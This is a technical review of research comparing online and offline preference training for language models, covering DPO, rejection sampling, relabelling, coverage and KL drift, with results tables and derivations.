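| Writers of the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| The original dataset, close to the starting policy | Baseline |
| Starting policy and online policy after 800 steps | Similar to the baseline, with the better of the two depending on the task |
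| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Worse than with one response from the starting policy |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, for both | Slightly better than the starting policy |

Even when the two responses differed greatly in quality, at least one had to come from the starting policy or something close to it. If this result holds more widely, correct labels cannot compensate for stored text that is too far from what the policy writes.

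### Ranking responses and writing them

Relabelling could also help indirectly, by making the policy better at telling good responses from bad ones. Tang and colleagues measured this ability by using each policy's implicit reward to rank the stored pairs. Offline policies agreed with the gold model on 60 to 70% of the pairs. Online policies wrote better responses, even though their agreement stayed slightly below 50%.

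Even among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate. Neither kind of policy could rank its own responses significantly better than chance. More accurate labels on old pairs would mainly improve ranking, which in these experiments did not reliably carry over to writing better responses.

### Where the difference narrows

On Chat Arena, the shuffled pairs gave results much closer to online training. Tang and colleagues conclude that the right responses may be enough on this dataset, whatever their order.

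The loss also matters. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a loss that trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair and ignores the worse one. Online training still beat ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where the two were similar and offline training did slightly better at high KL. But shuffling the online pairs no longer made much difference, so with this loss the policy benefited from the content of the fresh text even when it was trained on that text out of order.

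Shuffling also had less effect on larger policies. Tang and colleagues trained policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters with the same 770-million-parameter proxy. On two of the three tasks in this test, the shuffled runs came much closer to the online runs as the policies grew. The gap between online training and training on ordinary stored text also shrank, but far more slowly. The larger policies also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, so size was not the only difference.

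These exceptions still require online training, because the shuffled pairs come from a completed online run. But they suggest that how much timing matters depends on the loss and the size of the model, and current models are much larger than any that Tang and colleagues tested.

The experiments have other limits. Most used small policies and one contrastive loss, and all the evaluation prompts came from the training data. The gold model's labels lacked the human errors that relabelling is best suited to correct. A T5 proxy may learn another T5 model's preferences more easily than people's, which would favour the online run.

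### Human pairs against sampled pairs in 2023

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues at Google had already compared human-labelled stored pairs with newly sampled ones in *SLiC-HF* (2023). They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts. The direct method used 64,000 human comparisons of summaries that other models had written. In the sampled method, the SFT model wrote eight summaries of each post, and a model trained on the human comparisons was used to form labelled pairs from them.

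The experiments used two labellers, each with 11 billion parameters. A reward model scored each summary separately, and a ranking model compared two at a time. The ranking model also evaluated the final policies by comparing their summaries with human-written ones.

| Training pairs | Labeller | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | None | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| Stored summaries | People | 82.9% | 41.0 |
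| Sampled summaries | Reward model | 82.4% | 38.4 |
| Sampled summaries | Ranking model | 86.2% | 38.0 |

Sampled text with the reward model's labels did no better than the human pairs. Sampled text did better only when the ranking model both labelled it and judged the results. The ranking model also matched slightly more held-out human choices than the reward model (73.2% against 71.3%), so some of the improvement may be real. Zhao and colleagues did not ask human raters to compare the direct and sampled methods.

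Sampled text did make training more stable. With the direct method, the summaries kept getting longer without levelling off, so the result in the table depends on stopping at a good checkpoint. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this happened because the policy was trained on text unlike its own.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, added a method for choosing which sampled responses to use. Their method, RSO, has the SFT model write 64 responses to a prompt and keeps eight. It accepts a response with probability

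exp( (r − r_max) / β )

where r is the response's score and r_max is the highest score among the responses not yet accepted. With their β of 0.5, a response that scores 0.5 below the highest has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that scores 1 below has a 14% chance. The accepted responses approximate what a policy optimised for that reward model would write.

The next table compares policies trained with the DPO loss. The gold model's figures are win rates against the SFT target text, and the human figures show how often raters chose each policy's response as the best of the three.

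| Training pairs | Reddit, gold model | Reddit, people | Helpfulness, gold model | Helpfulness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text, human labels | 76.1% | 21% | 36.1% | 15% |
| SFT samples, model labels | 78.1% | 10% | 58.7% | 22% |
| RSO samples, model labels | 82.2% | 48% | 59.2% | 31% |

On the Reddit summaries, people chose the policy trained on human pairs about twice as often as the one trained on ordinary SFT samples. The gold model and two other automatic judges ranked the two policies in the opposite order. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about experiments that rely entirely on simulated judges, including those of Tang and colleagues.

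Like the experiments of Guo and colleagues, SLiC-HF and RSO change text and labels together. Moving to sampled pairs can also change the prompts and the number of pairs. The two sampled rows in the RSO table are easier to compare because they use the same labeller. Between those rows, choosing better text improved results in every column, though by only half a point for the gold model on helpfulness.

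The starting model wrote every RSO response, and the method only selected among them, so the selected text was better than average but not far from what the policy could already write. This may explain why RSO succeeded while training on the finished policy's responses gave poor results in the experiments of Tang and colleagues, even though both methods train on unusually good text.

### Sampling once and sampling repeatedly

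Xiong and colleagues compared DPO and RSO with a different model and controlled labels. A 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, fine-tuned on preferred responses, generated two answers to each of Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. A 13-billion-parameter gold reward model then labelled the pairs, and 77,000 remained after filtering. DPO trained on these pairs directly, while RSO used them to train a proxy reward model, which labelled new samples.

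As in Tang and colleagues' experiments, the judge itself labelled the stored text, while a proxy labelled the new text. Xiong and colleagues also used the gold model to choose the best DPO checkpoint, which gave DPO a further advantage.

RSO has a multi-round version because a single round can reject nearly every response. If typical responses score 1 below the best and β is 0.1, one round accepts only about one in 20,000. The multi-round version moves towards the same target gradually, drawing each round's responses from the policy the previous round produced.

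| Method | Text | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Not applicable | 0.27 |
| DPO | Stored | 2.15 |
| RSO | Sampled once from the starting policy | 2.25 |
| Multi-step RSO | Sampled again as the policy improved | 2.59 |

Sampling in one round raised the score by 0.10 over DPO, while sampling in several rounds raised it by 0.44. Multi-step RSO also did better than RSO at equal KL, and its answers were not longer on average than DPO's. In a GPT-4 comparison with DPO on 100 prompts, multi-step RSO won 37, lost 24 and tied 39. The larger gain from repeated sampling fits the shuffled-replay result, because both suggest that the text should be regenerated as the policy changes.

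### Soft labels on stored text

Hard gold labels don't record how strong each preference is, so Tang and colleagues' experiments can't show whether soft labels would have recovered some of the online advantage. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They argue that earlier work, including Tang and colleagues', overlooked the quality of the reward model as a cause of the online advantage.

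The gold reward model, based on Mistral 7B, was used to label pairs from HH-RLHF and later to evaluate the policies. The policies and the proxy reward model started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and were trained on the same pairs. The relabelling method, DP3O, mixes the original label with the proxy's probability and trains the policy on the result. Iterative DPO, the online method, used the current policy to generate several responses to each prompt and trained on the pair that the proxy ranked furthest apart. It ran for three rounds, each with different prompts.

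| Method | Win rate against the SFT model | Win rate against chosen responses | Average | Gain in gold reward | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Score distillation, as in Fisch and colleagues | 79.5% | 49.7% | 64.6% | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | 84.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 |

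These runs come close to the three-way test from the first section. On the average win rate, DP3O recovered (67.95 − 63.26) / (72.69 − 63.26), or about half, of the online advantage. The share was 0.71 for the win rate against the SFT model, but only 0.40 for the win rate against the chosen responses and 0.35 for the gain in gold reward. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but its average win rate was nearly five points lower.

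The comparison is not exact because it uses finished policies instead of policies at equal KL. As in the experiment of Swamy and colleagues, the new pairs were selected for their contrast, which could explain some of the remaining difference. DP3O's advantage over offline DPO is easier to interpret because both methods trained on the same text. Using a separate reward model's probabilities as soft labels produced a better policy than using probabilities from a DPO policy's implicit reward.

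Zhang and colleagues then flipped some of the original labels at random before training the proxy:

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, training on relabelled stored text beat training on fresh text. Both methods used the same kind of proxy, but DP3O kept the proxy's uncertainty and part of the original label, while iterative DPO turned every judgement into a hard label. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO's average win rate fell in each round, and the final policy had a lower gold reward than the model it started from.

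## Why fresh text helps when its labels add no human information

Online training usually did better in these experiments, even though its reward model was generally trained on the same pairs as the offline policy. Swamy and colleagues set out this puzzle formally, and researchers have proposed several explanations, which lead to different expectations about how much of the benefit relabelling can recover.

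### What the data-processing inequality rules out

Let H stand for what people prefer, D for the stored pairs with their human labels, R for a reward model trained on D, and L for the labels that R gives to fresh text. Each of these depends on people's preferences only through the one before it:

H → D → R → L

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

I(H; L) ≤ I(H; R) ≤ I(H; D)

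where I(H; L) is the mutual information, or how much knowing L reduces the uncertainty about H. Training a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any. Sampling new responses doesn't help either. As *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) explains, randomness can change what a model explores, but it carries information about the source only if something correlated with the source influences it.

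The inequality applies only if no other source of information enters the chain, such as other preference data or a stronger pretrained model underneath the reward model. Swamy and colleagues excluded both by training the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint on the same preference pairs.

Even in a closed chain, the inequality doesn't measure how easily a learner can use the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted text. It contains as much Shannon information about its topic as the plain text, but a reader can't use that information until someone decrypts it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by learning only from the rules and its own play. They argue that classical information theory doesn't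 account for what such a program learns because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. A reward model gives less reliable feedback than the rules of a game, since the rules determine the winner exactly and a reward model makes mistakes.

The earlier pair, with scores of 1.2 for A and 0.5 for B, shows how this could work in preference training. Suppose the reward model would give −2 to a third response, C, which repeats one phrase over and over. This score comes from the human choices in the dataset, so it contains no new human information. But a policy that trains only on A and B never receives that score, whatever label the pair has. If the policy writes C during online training, the reward model scores it and the next update makes C less likely.

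The policy could in principle have learned to avoid C from the stored pairs, as the reward model did. The two models are usually the same kind of network, so it isn't obvious why only the reward model would learn this.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, online and offline training produce the same policy. The simplest version of the proof has no reference policy. It sets β to 1 and rewards the policy for keeping its responses varied instead of for staying close to a reference. It then takes three steps:

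1. Offline training treats the policy as a reward model whose score for a response is log π(y|x). If policies and reward models can express the same functions, then both kinds of training minimise the same loss over the same functions. The best reward model therefore equals the logarithm of the best offline policy.
2. Reinforcement learning against a reward r leads to the policy proportional to exp(r).
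3. Here r is log π, and exp(log π) is π. Reinforcement learning therefore returns the offline policy.

A second theorem extends the result to DPO with a reference policy. Together the proofs rest on these assumptions:

- Reward models and policies can express the same functions.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
- In the version with a reference policy, the ideal solutions are among the policies that the network can represent.
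- Each loss has a single optimum. Swamy and colleagues assume this for simplicity and note that otherwise the two methods share the same set of optima.

The theorem doesn't require a large or varied dataset, but the last assumption matters a great deal when there are few pairs. If no pair includes C, almost any score for C is compatible with the data, so many reward models and policies fit equally well. Online and offline training may share the same set of solutions and still reach different ones.

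Soft relabelling would also return the same policy under these assumptions, because the offline policy already matches every probability the reward model assigns. All three runs in the three-way test would then tie, leaving no online advantage to recover. Any real advantage must come from at least one assumption failing.

### A gap that persists, and two cases where it closes

To find out which assumption fails, Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They kept the set-up from their experiment with the SFT model's own text, except that the original 93,000 pairs came from various models and had human labels. The offline policy and the reward model each trained on these pairs for one epoch, and the online runs again used the best and worst of 25 new summaries per post. Both routes used DPO with identical settings,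 and GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts.

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because a single online pass from the SFT model beat a single offline pass, and an online pass that started from the offline DPO policy beat a second offline pass over the stored pairs. The choice of judge doesn't explain it either. Swamy and colleagues also compared the policies without GPT-4o, using a common training objective that combines fit to the human data with a KL penalty, and the online pass still improved on the offline policy. This suggests that offline training had not reached the best policy available to it.

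The policy wrote all of its summaries in one batch before each online pass, so the text was not refreshed during the pass. The new pairs also had more contrast than most stored pairs. The main comparison had no relabelled run to separate these effects, but four variations help to narrow down the cause:

| Variation | Result |
|---|---|
| Smaller fractions of the preference dataset | Online training from the SFT model stayed 10 to 12 points of win rate ahead |
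| Nearly three times as many prompts for the online run | Almost no further improvement |
| Summaries of at most two words | Online training added about 1 point |
| Labels and evaluation based on word overlap with a human-preferred summary | Online training added nothing |

The extra prompts tested whether redundant examples make a good policy easier to find. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a Sudoku, which is easier to solve with more squares filled in, even if the original squares already determine the answer. If the online advantage came from such redundancy, more prompts should have increased it.

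The two-word summary test cut the maximum length from 53 tokens to 5 and used GPT-4o to write and label the pairs. The word-overlap test used ROUGE-L, which rewards a summary for containing the same words in the same order as a reference summary. A second offline epoch slightly raised the ROUGE-L score, so improvement was still possible, but the online run didn't improve it.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

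Swamy and colleagues conclude that judging text well is simpler to learn than writing it well. In their maze example, a few comparisons between routes that reach the exit and routes that run into walls are enough to learn what counts as success. Learning directly how to walk the maze requires comparisons that establish the best direction at every junction.

A language model faces a junction at every token. To write well, it has to learn how promising each possible next token is, which depends on everything that might follow:

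q(token) = β log( average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's continuations )

Suppose β is 0.1 and a token leads to two equally likely continuations, with rewards of 1 and 0. The token's value q is then 0.93. A reward model only has to score the two finished texts, while the policy has to learn the value of every token along the way, which depends on the reference policy's probabilities as well as on the reward.

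This difference alone doesn't explain the online advantage, because there are about as many possible policies as reward models of the same size. The explanation also depends on neural networks learning simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, which Swamy and colleagues support with earlier research. If so, reward-model training produces a fairly simple reward, and reinforcement learning only has to find a policy that is optimal for it, while offline training has to search among all policies. They also prove that offline training would match online training if it could restrict its search in the same way, but they know of no practical way to do this without first training a reward model.

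Several results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. Ordinary reward models also predicted unseen human choices better than policies trained as reward models did, and using the DPO reference policy made the predictions worse still. The steady gap of 10 to 12 points is less informative, because the account predicts no gap with unlimited data and so fits only if even the full dataset is far too small for a policy to learn to write from it directly.

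The two cases where the gap closed have other possible explanations. Shorter summaries are simpler to write, but there are also far fewer possible ones, so the stored pairs cover a larger share of them. In the word-overlap test, the reward model would need to memorise the reference summary for each post. If it failed, its labels on fresh text would be poor, and online training would fail under any explanation that depends on useful labels.

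In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of the argument. They trained Pythia 1B on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, an ordinary reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 98.0% of the time. A policy trained as a reward model did so 99.3% of the time, although it couldn't generate any correct routes. A policy can therefore learn to recognise correct answers without learning to generate them, so the difficulty of generating them can't be the general reason that policies are worse than reward models at judging answers.

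They also proved that a policy can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ, even if its chance of writing a correct response rises by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With a margin of 1 and a β of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. Even after that increase, a correct answer that started with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would almost never appear.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how much each kind of model depends on exact wording. An ordinary reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation of it, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A policy's implicit reward depends more directly on the exact tokens. In one test, both kinds of model learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, and both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models were still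 right every time, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. The ordinary models had no consistent advantage when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code.

This finding weakens one argument for Swamy and colleagues' account, but it doesn't refute their claim that a policy that writes good responses is harder to find than a reward model that judges them well. It also suggests why an explicit reward model might be more useful on fresh text than on old. Both kinds of model can fit the stored pairs, but the explicit model's advantage appears on responses that say similar things in different words, which the stored pairs don't include.

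### Stored pairs may leave the policy free to drift

Fresh text may also help by supplying responses that are missing from the dataset. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study coverage, which depends on the ratio between the probability that a policy gives a response and the probability that the reference policy gives it. They assume that the reference policy generated the stored pairs. Coverage is poor if the ratio can become very large, because the pairs then contain almost nothing about responses that the trained policy may generate often.

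They prove that DPO needs good coverage of every policy it might produce, while reinforcement learning needs it only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. In their counterexample, there are three possible responses, and the reference policy produces only the first two. Suppose DPO sets the rewards of those two just 0.01 too low. With a β of 0.1, each of their probabilities is then about 9.5% too low, and the missing 9.5% of the total goes to the third response, which may be terrible. The KL divergence is infinite because the reference policy never produces that response, even though the error on the stored text is tiny.

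Real language models give every response some probability, so the divergence is finite, but it can be very large. Reinforcement learning limits it by measuring KL on the policy's own responses. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β, which is 20 when R is 1 and β is 0.1. Developers can keep the scores bounded by clipping or normalising them.

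Song and colleagues used this result to design HyPO, which adds fresh text to DPO without labelling it. At each step, the method

1. computes the ordinary DPO loss on stored pairs with their original labels
2. has the current policy write new responses to the prompts
3. uses those responses only to estimate the KL divergence, and adds a penalty for it.

HyPO has no separate reward model, so any improvement over DPO comes from using fresh text to restrain the policy. The table shows results for Pythia models on the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge.

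| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO gained 4 to 6 points while staying much closer to the reference policy. On Llama 3 8B, trained on UltraFeedback, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, from 28.4% with DPO to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, the starting model scored 8.10, compared with 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. On the summaries, however, HyPO had a lower win rate than the reinforcement-learning method PPO had achieved in earlier work.

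Drift therefore seems to account for part of the online advantage, but probably not all of it. Swamy and colleagues add that some methods do well without a reference policy, and that online training also helps on tasks where staying close to the reference has little value. They also note that their online and offline runs used the same regularisation. That argument is weaker, because the DPO loss restrains the policy only on the text it trains on, so the same formula can have different effects on stored pairs and on the policy's own summaries.

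Coverage plausibly explains the two-word result, since a small dataset can include a much larger share of all two-word summaries than of longer ones. It does not explain as easily the shuffled replay of Tang and colleagues, in which the policy saw all the text from an online run but lost most of the advantage of online training on three of the four datasets.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) treats coverage as something that changes during training. Each update moves the policy closer to the ideal one, so its next responses give more information about the remaining errors. In the paper's simplified model, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows with log(1/ε) for online DPO and with 1/ε² for offline methods. For an error of 0.01, these factors are about 4.6 and 10,000. But the analysis assumes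 that every fresh pair is labelled according to people's true preferences, so it explains the value of collecting new human judgements. If a fixed reward model labelled the pairs instead, the same process would approach the policy that the reward model favours, including its mistakes.

### One of the models may be unable to express the answer

The equivalence theorem also fails if the policy or the reward model is too limited to represent the right solution. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse this case with unlimited human labels and perfect optimisation. Here RLHF means the classical method, with a separate reward model.

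| | Reward model can express people's preferences | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the ideal solution | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy cannot | RLHF does at least as well | Depends on the case, with a tie if both can express the same functions |

A limited policy can't be good at everything, so the training objective determines where it does worse. Reinforcement learning favors the available policy with the best balance of reward and KL divergence. DPO favors the one that best predicts people's choices, which may not be the one that writes the best responses. If the reward model is limited instead, DPO has the advantage because it learns directly from the human choices.

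Shi and colleagues tested these predictions by training GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, on safety preferences. Reinforcement learning beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and used a perfect reward model, but online DPO did better when they left the whole policy trainable and froze most of the reward model.

The policy's limited expressiveness does not easily explain the main result of Swamy and colleagues, who used DPO for both the online and offline runs. Shi and colleagues prove that when the policy is too limited, online DPO in some cases does no better than offline DPO, even with true human preferences on the fresh text. Online DPO did improve the Pythia policies, so either summarisation is not one of those cases or something else produced the gain.

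Their analysis of small datasets is closer to the puzzle, because it applies even when both models can express the right answer. Suppose that a response has d features but the reward depends on only k of them. In their example, where responses have two tokens, the error of the best reward model falls in proportion to

k log(d) / n

for n comparisons, while the error of a policy trained with DPO falls only in proportion to d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, these are about 69/n and 1,000/n, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many comparisons, ignoring constants. The policy loses the benefit of a simple reward because the value of the first token also depends on what the reference policy would write next. This brings in features that the reward itself ignores.

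The proof supports the idea that judging can be easier to learn than writing, but under special conditions. Its strongest result uses a method that restricts the reward model to a small number of features, which ordinary reward-model training does not explicitly do. A version that is efficient to compute has a weaker guarantee. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, ordinary reward models still ranked responses better than DPO policies, and their advantage grew as the dataset shrank.

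### Fresh text corrects what the policy writes now

Tang and colleagues put more weight on the changing source of the text. During offline training, the policy keeps getting better at ranking the same stored pairs, even after it has stopped writing anything like them. During online training, a small improvement in the policy changes the next batch of responses. The policy therefore never trains on one set long enough to become good at ranking it, but each update acts on text it currently writes.

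Their measurements fit this description. The chosen responses in the stored pairs became less likely over time in both online and offline runs, most clearly in the offline ones. Both policies therefore shifted probability towards other text, but only the online policy received labels on that text. The proxy model was considerably more accurate than either policy at ranking the responses produced during online training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* likewise notes that online preference training can expose ranking errors that fixed comparisons hide, but can only correct responses the policy produces.

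Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the policy needs such corrections, since with a complete reward model one could in theory calculate the best policy without sampling any text from the current one. But that calculation would have to cover every possible continuation. Sampling directs the limited training towards responses that the policy is likely to write.

Their own results are a more serious problem for the constant-correction explanation. The online run that started from the SFT model used one batch of text written before training began, yet it beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points. Constant correction can't explain that gain, though the match between the text and the starting policy might. Correction better explains the further improvement from sampling the offline DPO policy, because those summaries could reveal mistakes that offline training had introduced. The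 same improvement appeared when all the original pairs came from the SFT model, so it doesn't depend on a mismatch between the dataset and the starting policy.

### What the explanations imply for relabelling

Relabelling trains the policy on the reward model's judgements, but only for responses already in the dataset. Its expected benefit therefore depends on whether the policy mainly needs better labels for those responses or labels for new ones.

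| If the online advantage comes from | Hard relabelling of stored text | Soft relabelling of stored text |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model that learns more from limited data | Helps if it corrects wrong labels | Should recover part of the advantage |
| Drift towards responses missing from the dataset | Recovers little | Limits the gap within each pair, but leaves other responses free |
| A policy too limited to express the answer | No benefit even with unlimited data | No benefit even with unlimited data |
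| Correction of what the policy currently writes | Recovers little | Recovers little |

If the advantage comes from a better-trained reward model, the text doesn't have to be fresh. Scoring a large, varied collection of old responses should recover more of that advantage than relabelling the original pairs alone. The paraphrase test of Razin and colleagues suggests that paraphrases of the stored responses would be especially useful, because the reward model's judgements differ most from the policy's on paraphrased text.

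The evidence so far favours a combination of causes. Tang and colleagues' offline policies did not match online training even with perfect hard labels, which counts against wrong labels as the main cause. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, soft labels recovered about half of online training's advantage in average win rate, which is more than would be expected from drift or current mistakes alone. HyPO's gain came from the opposite change, keeping the original labels and adding unlabelled fresh text.

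An experiment could combine these two partial remedies by training on softly relabelled pairs and using fresh responses only for the KL penalty. If this matched full online training at equal KL, better labels and control of drift would be enough to explain the advantage of online training. A remaining gap would suggest that it also helps to have the reward model judge the policy's current responses.

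## When stored text or another model's text works as well

If a policy writes poor responses, the reward model can only rank one poor answer above another when it labels fresh samples, and the policy may learn more from a dataset written by better models. Several studies from 2025 tested this by varying the source of the text while using the same reward model or answer checker to label all of it.

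### A stronger model's responses

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of preference pairs for training a Mistral 7B model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but little other post-training. For the first set, the model generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. The public reward model ArmoRM scored them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses became the chosen and rejected ones. The second set used responses from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model. ArmoRM labelled both sets, so only the text differed, and DPO on Qwen's text gave a clearly higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

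Models that were already fully instruction-tuned did slightly better when trained on their own text. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and ArmoRM was again the labeller in every case.

| Model | Before DPO | Qwen's text | Own text | Own text with Qwen's opening words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.6% | 46.9% | 48.1% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 47.9% | 65.8% | 68.4% | 71.9% |

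Llama 3 gained 95% as much from Qwen's text as from its own, and Gemma gained 87% as much. The choice of model to write the text still mattered, since Gemma reached only 57.2% on responses from Athene-70B, another large model.

In the last column, Qwen writes the first two to eight tokens of each response and the policy writes the rest. A better opening can change the whole answer. In one example, the policy refused to describe an event but gave a detailed account when the response opened with "A few years ago". For Gemma, using Qwen's openings raised the average reward from 0.147 to 0.150, close to the 0.151 of Qwen's full responses, and the text stayed almost as typical of Gemma as Gemma's own responses. Tuning may explain part of the improvement in win rate, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best training settings for this method but used recommended settings for the policy's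 own text.

*CroCo* (2026) reports a less favourable result from cross-lingual training. With the rest of the pipeline unchanged, EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from the responses of a 3-billion-parameter model, much less than from its own. *CroCo* attributes the smaller gain to the source of the text rather than its quality, but the two are hard to separate because the other model is only a third of EuroLLM-9B's size.

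*P²-DPO* (2026) argues that DPO can't learn from responses the reference model would almost never write, because their implicit reward becomes so large that the update vanishes. This can't be true at the first step, when every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight may shrink quickly afterwards, since an unlikely response can become much more likely. But the gains from Qwen's text show that DPO can learn a good deal from another model before then.

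### Relabelled pairs before fresh ones

Qwen's responses were new text, though the policy didn't write them. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* instead used the stored UltraFeedback pairs and compared them with fresh pairs. PairRM labelled both kinds. Each model went through two rounds of DPO. Before each round that used fresh pairs, the current policy wrote two responses to every prompt. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

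| Text used | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Stored, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| Fresh, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
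| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 2.2% |

Llama 3 did better with fresh text in both rounds. Zephyr did best with relabelled stored text in the first round and fresh text in the second, scoring 14 points higher than with two fresh rounds. The three weakest models did better with stored text in all nine comparisons, but most of the differences are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 5% has a sampling error of up to about 0.8 points.

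*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* explains the pattern by dividing alignment into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has learned little about the labeller's preferences and rarely writes a good response, so it benefits from varied pairs. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already write good responses and benefits more from high-quality text.

To check whether variety and quality explain the difference, the researchers had Llama 3 write pairs for Zephyr. These responses were better than the stored ones but less varied. The researchers measured variety as the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair. At the start, Zephyr gained 5.4 points from Llama's text and 12.7 from the stored text. After a round of training on stored text, it gained 8.6 points from Llama's text and 3.0 from more stored text.

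Contrast within each pair is another possible explanation. The two responses in an UltraFeedback pair often come from different models, whereas one model wrote both responses in the Llama pairs and in the fresh pairs. The Mistral experiment also fits the stage account poorly, because the Mistral model was similar to Zephyr but learned more from Qwen's high-quality text than from its own. A single model wrote each set, but picking the best and worst of five responses may have provided the contrast that two random samples lacked.

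The stages do lead to a cheap practical test:

1. Have the current policy write two responses to each of about 2,000 prompts.
2. Use the reward model to compare each of them with both stored responses to the same prompt.
3. Train on the stored text if it wins more than half of these comparisons, and on fresh text otherwise.

Before any DPO, the policy's own text won 62% of comparisons for Llama 3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. (The paper's printed formula for this score reverses the two counts, but its decision rule and results fit this reading.) The test picked the better text in 14 of the 15 DPO comparisons. The exception was Zephyr after a fresh round, when its own text won 58% of the comparisons but the stored text gave the better policy.

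The test did worse in one run with the SLiC-HF loss. After a round on stored text, its result favored training Llama 3 on fresh text next, but the model's win rate then fell sharply to 12.7%, compared with 28.2% after a second round on stored text. The test's result also depends on the reward model and the dataset, so the same policy can pass with one dataset and fail with another.

### How good the chosen response has to be

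Relabelling can change which response in a pair is marked as chosen, but it can't add a response better than both. How much this matters depends on whether DPO needs good chosen responses or only a clear difference between the chosen and rejected ones.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested how the quality of the chosen and rejected responses affects training, using Tülu 3 8B, an open model, after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers used a single Skywork reward model to rank five responses per prompt. On UltraFeedback prompts, with the worst response always rejected, replacing a low-ranked chosen response with the best one raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always chosen, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected response varied.

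The paper's theory gives a reason. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws, with distributions π_w and π_l, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref · ( π_w / π_l )^(1/β)

When β is 1, a kind of response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones becomes twice as likely relative to a neutral response. When β is 0.1, it becomes about 1,000 times as likely. Relabelling can change the ratio for text in the dataset, but it adds no information about good responses that the dataset lacks, so the coverage problem remains.

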